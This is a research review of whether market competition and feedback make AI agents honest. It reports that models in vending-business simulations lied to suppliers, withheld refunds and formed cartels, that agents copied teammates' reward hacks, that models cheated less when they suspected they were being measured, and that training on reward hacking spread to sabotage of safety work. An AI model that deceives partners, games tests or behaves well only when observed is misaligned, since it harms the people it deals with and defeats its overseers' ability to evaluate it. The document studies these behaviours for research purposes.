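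In September, Andon also tested Opus 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7. None colluded. Opus 5.5 considered joining a price agreement about thirty times and decided against it each time, whereas Opus 5 had proposed or joined one in every Arena game. But Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models lied to suppliers. Andon counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up.

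Opus 5.5, for example, told a new supplier that its previous one had charged about a fifth less than it really had, and had done so "for months". Opus had dealt with the previous supplier for about three weeks. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that nobody had charged it for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that its policy should be to hide duplicate deliveries from suppliers.

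These models had therefore stopped one kind of misconduct but not another. A model can learn that cartels are forbidden without becoming more honest in general, which is one reason a good result on one kind of test is weak evidence of a model's overall disposition.

### Whether lying earned more

Some lies worked. On day 6 of one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a can of soda and had failed to get its supplier to lower the price to $1.00. It told another supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and that supplier matched the price. This would save $350 on a thousand cans. Nobody knows whether the supplier would have given the same price to a buyer who simply asked.

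Across models, the link between lying and profit disappears:

| Model | Average balance after a solo year | Did Andon catch it lying to suppliers? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | No |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Yes |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Yes |
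| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | No |

The six models that lied to suppliers averaged about $10,700, and the three that didn't averaged about $10,900. Adding Opus 4.8 would lower the honest average. We can't infer much from this comparison about how much lying earns, because the models differ in skill as well as honesty and all three honest ones come from the same company. But it does show a model can finish at the top without lying. GPT-6 Astra beat the less honest GPT-6 Sol by about $1,100, although Astra cost $810 to run for a simulated year and Sol cost $104.

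Opus 4.6 seems to have gained less from withholding refunds than from bargaining. Its review of the year listed the hundreds of dollars saved on refunds as a success. If it saved $500, that was about 6% of its final balance, an amount that good buying and pricing can easily make up. In April GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 in the Arena while dealing cleanly with suppliers and customers, according to Blockchain News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena*, which relays a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In the solo test, however, Opus 4.7 earned about $3,400 more than GPT-5.5.

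Opus 5 didn't win its Arena round either, despite its cartels and withheld refunds. It finished with about $7,000, compared with about $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $3,200 for Kimi K3. Fable 5, the only model in its Arena games to start a price-fixing scheme, came last, behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8.

The fall in solo results from $11,182 to $9,235 must have a cause other than Opus 5.5's refusal to collude, because a model working alone has no rivals to collude with.

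### What the simulation punished and what the models believed

Vending-Bench's rules determine whether lying should be profitable. Andon's list of what drives sales includes the day of the week, the season, the weather and the price, but not how the seller has treated earlier customers, so refusing a refund may not reduce later sales. The hazards Andon describes include crooked suppliers and late deliveries, but not suppliers who share information about a buyer. If nobody checks a claimed quote, the detection probability is close to zero and the inequality for honest dealing fails however patient the agent is.

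In the Arena, models had a tool for reporting one another's unfair behaviour. Before agreeing to raise prices, Opus 4.8 considered whether a rival might report it, and went ahead because it saw no rule against price agreements.

A lie under these conditions is therefore weak evidence that a model would also lie to suppliers who talk to one another. Restraint is more informative. GPT-6 Astra passed up lies that would probably have gone unpunished, which a purely profit-seeking agent would do only if it feared a hidden penalty or hadn't thought of lying.

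Such fears are common, because the models often realise that they are in a simulation. This can make their behaviour worse or better. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were only "part of the simulation anyway". Opus 4.8 at times wondered what punishments the designers might have programmed, and behaved better as a result.

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, went further. It remembered the research paper about the benchmark, including how the designers had modelled demand for each product, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. When a supplier went bankrupt, it suspected a trap, and when a customer complained, it suspected a test question. It was partly right, since the benchmark's description mentions dishonest suppliers and demands for refunds. But it placed only small orders, missed out on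 wholesale prices, and came twelfth. An agent that thinks its partners are fictional has no reason to be kind to them or protect its reputation, so its behaviour may reveal little about how it would treat real partners.

The samples are small as well. Andon's averages come from five or six solo runs per model, and the September Arena results from four games. Opus 5's balance has a margin of error of about $2,100 either way, so its $245 lead over Opus 4.7 could easily be due to chance. In a separate set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a gap at least that large would still occur about one time in ten. The quoted emails are good evidence that models told particular lies, but they were picked from thousands of messages, so they don't show how often a model lies.

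### Trials with real money

An AI agent running a real business has real customers and an owner who can switch it off. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* (MMM-Bench), AI models invent their own businesses and try to make a profit in the real world. An early tally covers 15 businesses, whose products include funeral programmes and calls about Santa's sleigh. Together they had made 12 sales and lost $2,742. All were losing money, with losses ranging from $18 to $503. Models from the same AI companies multiply their money many times over in the simulated year, which suggests that the simulation leaves out much of what makes business hard. There are too few customers so far to tell whether honest businesses do better.

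Earlier trials gave the agents an existing shop or machine to run. Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed a small store in Anthropic's office for about a month, and the company's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that it came close to success but failed in curious ways. When Anthropic and the *Wall Street Journal* later put agents in charge of a kiosk in the newspaper's offices, the business went broke after buying a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. These agents had trouble managing their own money, which is a different failing from cheating customers.

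By August 2025, Andon Labs was running seven real vending machines with six different models. The machines had taken in more than $14,000 from over 500 people. *Safety Report August 2025* (Andon Labs, 2025) lists deception, power-seeking and scams against customers among the behaviours the company monitored. Those models were much less capable than the ones that now lie to simulated suppliers, so good behaviour from them wouldn't tell us what a skilled negotiator does with real money at stake.

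### When the future, the penalty or the observer goes away

The experiments with people measured the effect of dependence by removing one part of it at a time. The studies of AI agents allow some similar comparisons, though most of these studies had another purpose.

Erlei and Meub's experts always knew which round was the last. Their statistical model implies that, among experts with no stated goal, being recognisable reduced under-treatment by about 9 percentage points in the first round and only about 2 in the last. This resembles how people cooperate less as a known end approaches. But the model fits a straight line through all 16 rounds, so it can't show whether the experts changed suddenly near the end, and they cheated so often throughout that cheating had little room to increase. The vending models also know their closing date, but they don't wait until then to lie. The lies to suppliers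 that Andon quotes include some from days 6, 200 and 303.

A customer asking for a refund is much like the powerless receiver in a dictator game. Opus 5 paid $8.54 in refunds over six games, which suggests that it gave very little weight to people who could only ask. Models have also taken advantage of weak competitors. Opus 4.6 sold chocolate bars at a steep markup to rivals that were desperate for stock, and Fable 5 planned to make a competitor depend on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. These are individual incidents, and they don't show how the same model would have treated a partner who could retaliate.

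Yang and colleagues' market offers a cleaner comparison, because only the consequences of lying differed at the outset. Sellers did not hold back from lying when it no longer lost them sales.

Some tests also vary whether a model thinks its behaviour is being measured. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong writer peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2 a task on which it was known to cheat. It cheated in about a third of attempts, but in fewer than a tenth when its instructions included a line mentioning that the task measured behaviour. The same line made almost no difference to Fable 5.1, which cheated more than half the time. The experiment took a few days and covered only one task, and the cheating involved taking a forbidden shortcut, not betraying a partner. Still, the result fits an agent that behaves well because it thinks it is being observed.

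In Anthropic's own tests, suspicion of being tested influenced a real choice by Mythos 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5.2, in more than two fifths of the audit transcripts. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little idea of whether the suspicion made the model behave better or worse. Anthropic accepts that such suspicion makes behaviour in real settings harder to predict (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). If models usually behave better when they suspect a test, then tests make them look more honest than they are. Tests can also make models look less honest than they are, as Fable 5's excuse for not paying simulated customers shows.

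## What competitive feedback teaches AI models

Losing a sale in a simulated market can change a language model permanently only if somebody trains it on what customers chose. This training makes the model more like whichever versions of itself people or other agents preferred. Nobody scores the model for being good, so this is the closest that AI research has come to letting the social world shape an agent's values. Agents can also change without training, by rewriting their own instructions or copying one another.

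### Training on what an audience prefers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated audiences. In the sales task, a model read an Amazon product description and wrote competing pitches. Twenty simulated customers with different personalities, all played by GPT-4o mini, read two pitches, wrote down their thoughts and chose one. The researchers then trained the model to write more like the pitch that most customers preferred. A variant also trained the model to predict the customers' thoughts. They used the same procedure for campaign statements based on politicians' biographies and social media posts based on news articles.

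Each trained model then competed against its untrained version, and GPT-4o checked the messages against the original descriptions, biographies and articles for false or misleading claims. El and Zou report a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% gain in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation.

These figures are easy to misread. A 6.3% gain in sales means that the trained model won 56.3% of its contests instead of half. The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing is a rise from 2.28% of pitches to 2.60%, or about three more misleading pitches in every thousand. The sales figures also combine two training methods, and the election figures combine two models. Results from the variant that predicts customers' thoughts can be compared directly:

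| Task and model | Contests won against untrained self | False or misleading messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |

Dishonesty rose in five of the six cases, despite instructions to stay truthful. But the headline figures overstate the link between lying and winning. Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate, while Qwen's sales barely improved as its pitches became more misleading.

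The simulated customers had no way to punish a lie. They saw the pitches but not the product description, never received the product, and never dealt with the seller again. In one example, a trained model claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, which the description didn't mention. A real buyer who received a hard plastic case might return it and leave a bad review. In the simulation, the probability of detection and the value of continued dealings were both zero, so any gain from lying made it worthwhile.

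The experiment therefore shows what models learn from competition when only persuasion is rewarded. It doesn't test the reply based on cooperation, which concerns partners who discover deception and deal with the agent again. But some real audiences are not much better able to catch falsehoods than the simulated ones, since few people check the death toll in a social media post. The people who compared pairs of product descriptions for El and Zou also had only the text to judge by, and they preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 cases (56%).

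### Bidders that rewrite their own instructions

In *Evolving Deception* (2026), Ying, Dai and colleagues had AI agents compete for contracts in 50 business scenarios. Each bidder had a private profile listing its true skills, costs and timelines. GPT-4o played the client, who saw only what the bidders said. It also played a separate auditor, who could compare those statements with the profiles.

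After a bidding session, an agent reread the record, including its opponent's statements, and worked out what had helped or hurt it. It then rewrote its own instructions for the next session. This "self-evolution" changed only the instructions, not the model's weights as training would. The researchers tested a single revision.

These are the results for agents that nobody had told they were allowed to deceive:

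| Model | Bids won before revision | Bids won after | Turns containing deception before | Turns containing deception after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6% | 48% | 64% | 78% |
| Qwen3-Max | 8% | 44% | 52% | 68% |
| Grok 4 | 10% | 40% | 36% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% | 36% | 54% | 70% |
| Kimi K2 | 2% | 32% | 44% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% | 20% | 40% | 60% |

Every model won more often and deceived in more of its turns. But the agents were lying in at least 84% of sessions before they revised anything. GPT-5's average number of false claims per session rose only from 3.5 to 3.9, while its wins rose eightfold. Its lies may have become more convincing, or its bids may have improved in ways unrelated to lying.

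Some agents were told to look for honest strategies when they revised. They could still win, and Gemini won every bid, but it is less clear that they were honest. Although Gemini and Kimi deceived in only about 40% of their turns, they made more than five false claims per session, compared with fewer than four for agents without this guidance. Ying and colleagues interpret the higher figure as a sign that honest bidders need more elaborate rhetoric, even though they define it as a count of deceptive claims. The experiment therefore shows that agents can win while aiming for honesty, but not that they can win while behaving honestly.

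Deceptive strategies also worked better in new settings. When the researchers tested strategies developed in one scenario in nine others, Gemini and Qwen won every contract when they used deceptive strategies. Qwen's honesty-guided strategy won 67%, still far more than the 11–22% that agents won without revision. One plausible reason is that a bidder can claim to meet every requirement of almost any contract, while an honest bid has to rely on the strengths the bidder really has in each case.

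Ying and colleagues call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", meaning that no rare alternative can displace it once nearly everyone uses it. One revision by individual agents can't establish that. A test would need a population in which honest bidders could appear and spread, and clients who learned whether the winner had done the promised work. The researchers acknowledge that their simulation may not capture long-term reputation.

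### Copying a teammate's cheat

Agents also learn what is acceptable from their colleagues. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on *reward hacking*, which means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in how the work is graded. The experiments used 20,111 agents, and Vaid fixed the design and predictions of each experiment in advance. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests contained a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass it. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the test and told agents to stop and report a task they couldn't complete.

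Most of the experiments used an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Only 7% of its agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could read a shared record of one another's code, and an automatic check marked code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Among agents who saw that the check had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated too.

Rejecting cheats only partly stopped other agents from copying them. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. In another, agents also read in the record that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalised the teammate who wrote it. This reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Agents probably kept copying because even a rejected cheat showed them how to pass a test that honest work could not pass.

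Honest teammates had more influence if they spoke early. When one of them posted a warning in the team chat about the faulty test, 20% of agents cheated if the record didn't show whether the cheat had passed, but 82% cheated if the record already labelled it as accepted. Vaid also planted one cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Without any labels, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings.

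So whether an agent learns honesty from dealing with others depends on what those others accept. An agent surrounded by cheats whom others tolerate may learn from them as readily as from honest partners. Models also differ. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But it lied to suppliers in Vending-Bench about what it had been paying, so its refusal to cheat on tests did not extend to bargaining.

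### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, because it had made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*, or eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), as well as flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

ChatGPT's users can rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the update added these ratings to the signals that determined which answers training would reinforce. In an early assessment, OpenAI thought this and other changes together had weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company did not report an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings. The update also changed how the model used memories of earlier conversations, which made the flattery worse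 in some cases.

In a trial before the launch, the small number of users who tried OpenAI's updated model seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response. OpenAI completed the launch on a Friday, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday, and began restoring the old version on Monday.

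Unlike the simulated customers in the sales experiment, these users were real people who could stop using the product. But they rated answers long before they could know how the advice would turn out. If the model encouraged someone to quit a job, they might give the answer a thumbs-up that evening and regret quitting a month later, but the rating would still count in the model's favour. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and said it planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

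Users' reactions also helped expose the problem, since OpenAI was monitoring them during the weekend after the launch. The ratings had helped make the model more sycophantic, but the quick backlash against its flattery put pressure on the company, which had a written standard discouraging sycophancy and could restore an older model.

### Training that produces cooperation

A model's training partners can affect whether it learns to cooperate. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks to play 100-round games of the prisoner's dilemma, rewarding each network only for its own score. Each network played half its games against another learning network and half against simple strategies drawn at random, without being told which kind of opponent it faced. The networks learned to cooperate with one another.

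They learned to cheat instead if the researchers removed the random strategies or told each network whom it was playing. The researchers traced the reason in stages:

1. A network that meets many unknown opponents learns to watch what each one does and adjust during the game.
2. That makes it vulnerable to extortion. A new network, trained against a fixed copy of such a player, learned to exploit its adjustments and take the larger share of the points.
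3. When two networks that had learned extortion played each other, each one's pressure pushed the other towards cooperation. Further training reinforced the change.

Cooperation was rewarded here because the partners met many times, responded to each other's conduct and could both apply pressure. The second stage shows what the same training produces when only one side can keep learning across games. Press and Dyson similarly found that an opponent that adapts to an extortioner ends up with a bad deal.

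Language models start out more cooperative than untrained networks, but ordinary training can remove that cooperativeness. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues trained several open models to maximise their own scores in three two-player games, and all of them became greedy. In one game, each player privately got a hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the coins they had to divide were worth ten times as much to the player with the winning hand. Neither could work out what the coins were worth without learning the other's hand. After training, the models still told each other their hands truthfully, but they no longer divided the coins fairly and each tried to take them all.

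The researchers got better results with a method called Advantage Alignment, which changes how training scores each action. Leaving out discounting, the rule is:

**score for an action = own gain + β × partner's gain × own recent gains**

The rule measures gains against what the player would normally expect, and β sets how much the partner's result matters. Suppose β is 0.5 and an action loses the player 1 point but gives its partner 3. If the player's recent gains add up to 2, the score is −1 + 0.5 × 3 × 2 = 2, so training encourages the generous action. If it has recently lost 2 points, the score is −1 − 3 = −4, and training discourages it. The rule favours helping partners when the player has recently gained and hurting them when it has recently lost, much as Tit for Tat does.

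With this rule, players averaged 2.96 points a round in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. With β at zero, they averaged 1, which is what two players earn by always cheating. Even with the rule, two of eight training runs ended in greedy play. The method also requires data on the partner's gains during training, which competing companies would have little reason to share.

The best evidence for the reply from cooperation came when Piche and colleagues gave new models ordinary, self-interested training against fixed partners. A model trained against GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that was too trusting, learned to exploit it, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock in order to get more coins. A model trained against a partner that had been trained with Advantage Alignment learned to cooperate. It was not rewarded for being fair, but learned to be fair because its partner answered greed with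 greed. People had to build that partner first.

### A value, a habit or a reading of the incentives

Pairing these players with a partner who never retaliates can show what they learned, much as the dictator game does with people. In the coin game, the models trained with Advantage Alignment earned 44.9 points against highly cooperative partners, who earned 37.1. In a similar game without messages, the scores were 134 to 103. In both games, the models seem mostly to have followed the incentives. But in the prisoner's dilemma, the same kind of model kept cooperating with a partner that always cooperated, although cheating would have earned it more, so it seems to have learned a habit of cooperating even when that earned less.

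Baum, Binkytė and colleagues argue in *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) that reward can't be expected to teach more than the incentives do. A penalty leads an agent to weigh what it gains by breaking a rule against the punishment, as drivers do with speed cameras, and training penalizes only the violations that somebody notices. Imagine two versions of an AI agent that negotiates deals by email and must never disclose private messages. The first never discloses them, and the second does so only when nobody will notice. When monitoring works, both keep the messages private, so training can't distinguish them. But if in 5 of 100 negotiations only an unnoticed disclosure would close the deal, the second version closes 5 more deals and earns more reward.

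This is the problem of the two bicycle sellers again, except that training may favour the worse one. The argument explains well what the reward favours, but Baum and colleagues don't claim that every training run produces the second version. Knowing when nobody is watching takes extra skill, and a model might learn the simpler rule of never disclosing anything. We need experiments to find out what models learn beyond the conduct that earned the reward.

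Within a single conversation, cheating carried over to new work. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the next problem, where the record was empty, compared with 32% of those who had seen no cheat. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem. The models' weights never changed, so the carryover was at most a temporary habit.

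Training can affect more than the behavior it rewards. In November 2025, Anthropic published a study, led by Monte MacDiarmid, of models that had read about reward hacks and were then trained on tasks where such cheating earned reward. As Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) recount in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, the models learned to cheat. At about the same point in training, they began to misbehave in other ways, including attempts to sabotage safety work. This suggests that they had learned something more general than which cheats earned reward.

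One explanation is that a language model learns from text to imitate many kinds of character, and later training selects among them. Rewarding a model for cheating makes it more like a character who cheats, and such characters tend to have other faults. A remedy tested in the Anthropic study gives this some support. Telling the model during training that the misbehaviour is wanted weakens the spread from cheating to other faults, perhaps because cheating with permission suggests a less dishonest character.

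If bad conduct can spread in this way, good conduct might too. Jagadeesh and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, tested this by replacing 5% of a model's usual training with conversations that rewarded fifteen good traits, among them honesty, fairness and openness to correction. Compared with a model that had the same amount of ordinary training, it did better on 44 of 53 tests that were not part of the training, by an average of 9 percentage points across all 53. Some of the other results make it unlikely that the model had only learned to handle the particular situations it trained on:

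- When the good-conduct training covered only health conversations, the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests outside health. On impossible programming tasks like Vaid's, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 14% to 40%.
- When the researchers used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead, they found no significant improvement on the ten tests they checked. The improvement therefore came from what they rewarded, and not from the conversations alone.
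- After later training on bad medical advice, the model's score on a test of general misalignment fell by 8 points, compared with 36 for a model that had not been through reinforcement learning. That difference might come from reinforcement learning in general and not from the good traits in particular.

Gains were smaller on the 16 tests based on real users' conversations, averaging 3.6 points. This may be partly because the model behaves better when it suspects a test, which the researchers don't rule out. Similarly, *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) reports that a different kind of training, in which a model imitates principled answers in some areas of safety, also made the model safer in areas left out of the training.

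Rewarding a model's honesty can make its other behaviour more honest too, at least when the people giving the reward intend to reward honesty. Jagadeesh and colleagues gave each conversation its own criteria for a good answer, so a model couldn't earn full marks just by avoiding complaints. A market has no such criteria, and none of these experiments involved training a model in a market that punished lies and then testing its honesty elsewhere.

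The result of such training might depend on which character the model most associates with dealing honestly with customers. Books and articles describe many merchants who are honest on principle and many who are honest because it is good for business. In Peysakhovich and Rand's experiments, the effect of rewarding cooperation carried over to how participants treated powerless strangers, but those participants had grown up among other people. Even if a model took on the principled character, it might discard the trait on reflection, as Soares objects. Retraining on bad medical advice tests whether outsiders can undo good behaviour, but not whether the model would keep it after examining its own reasons.
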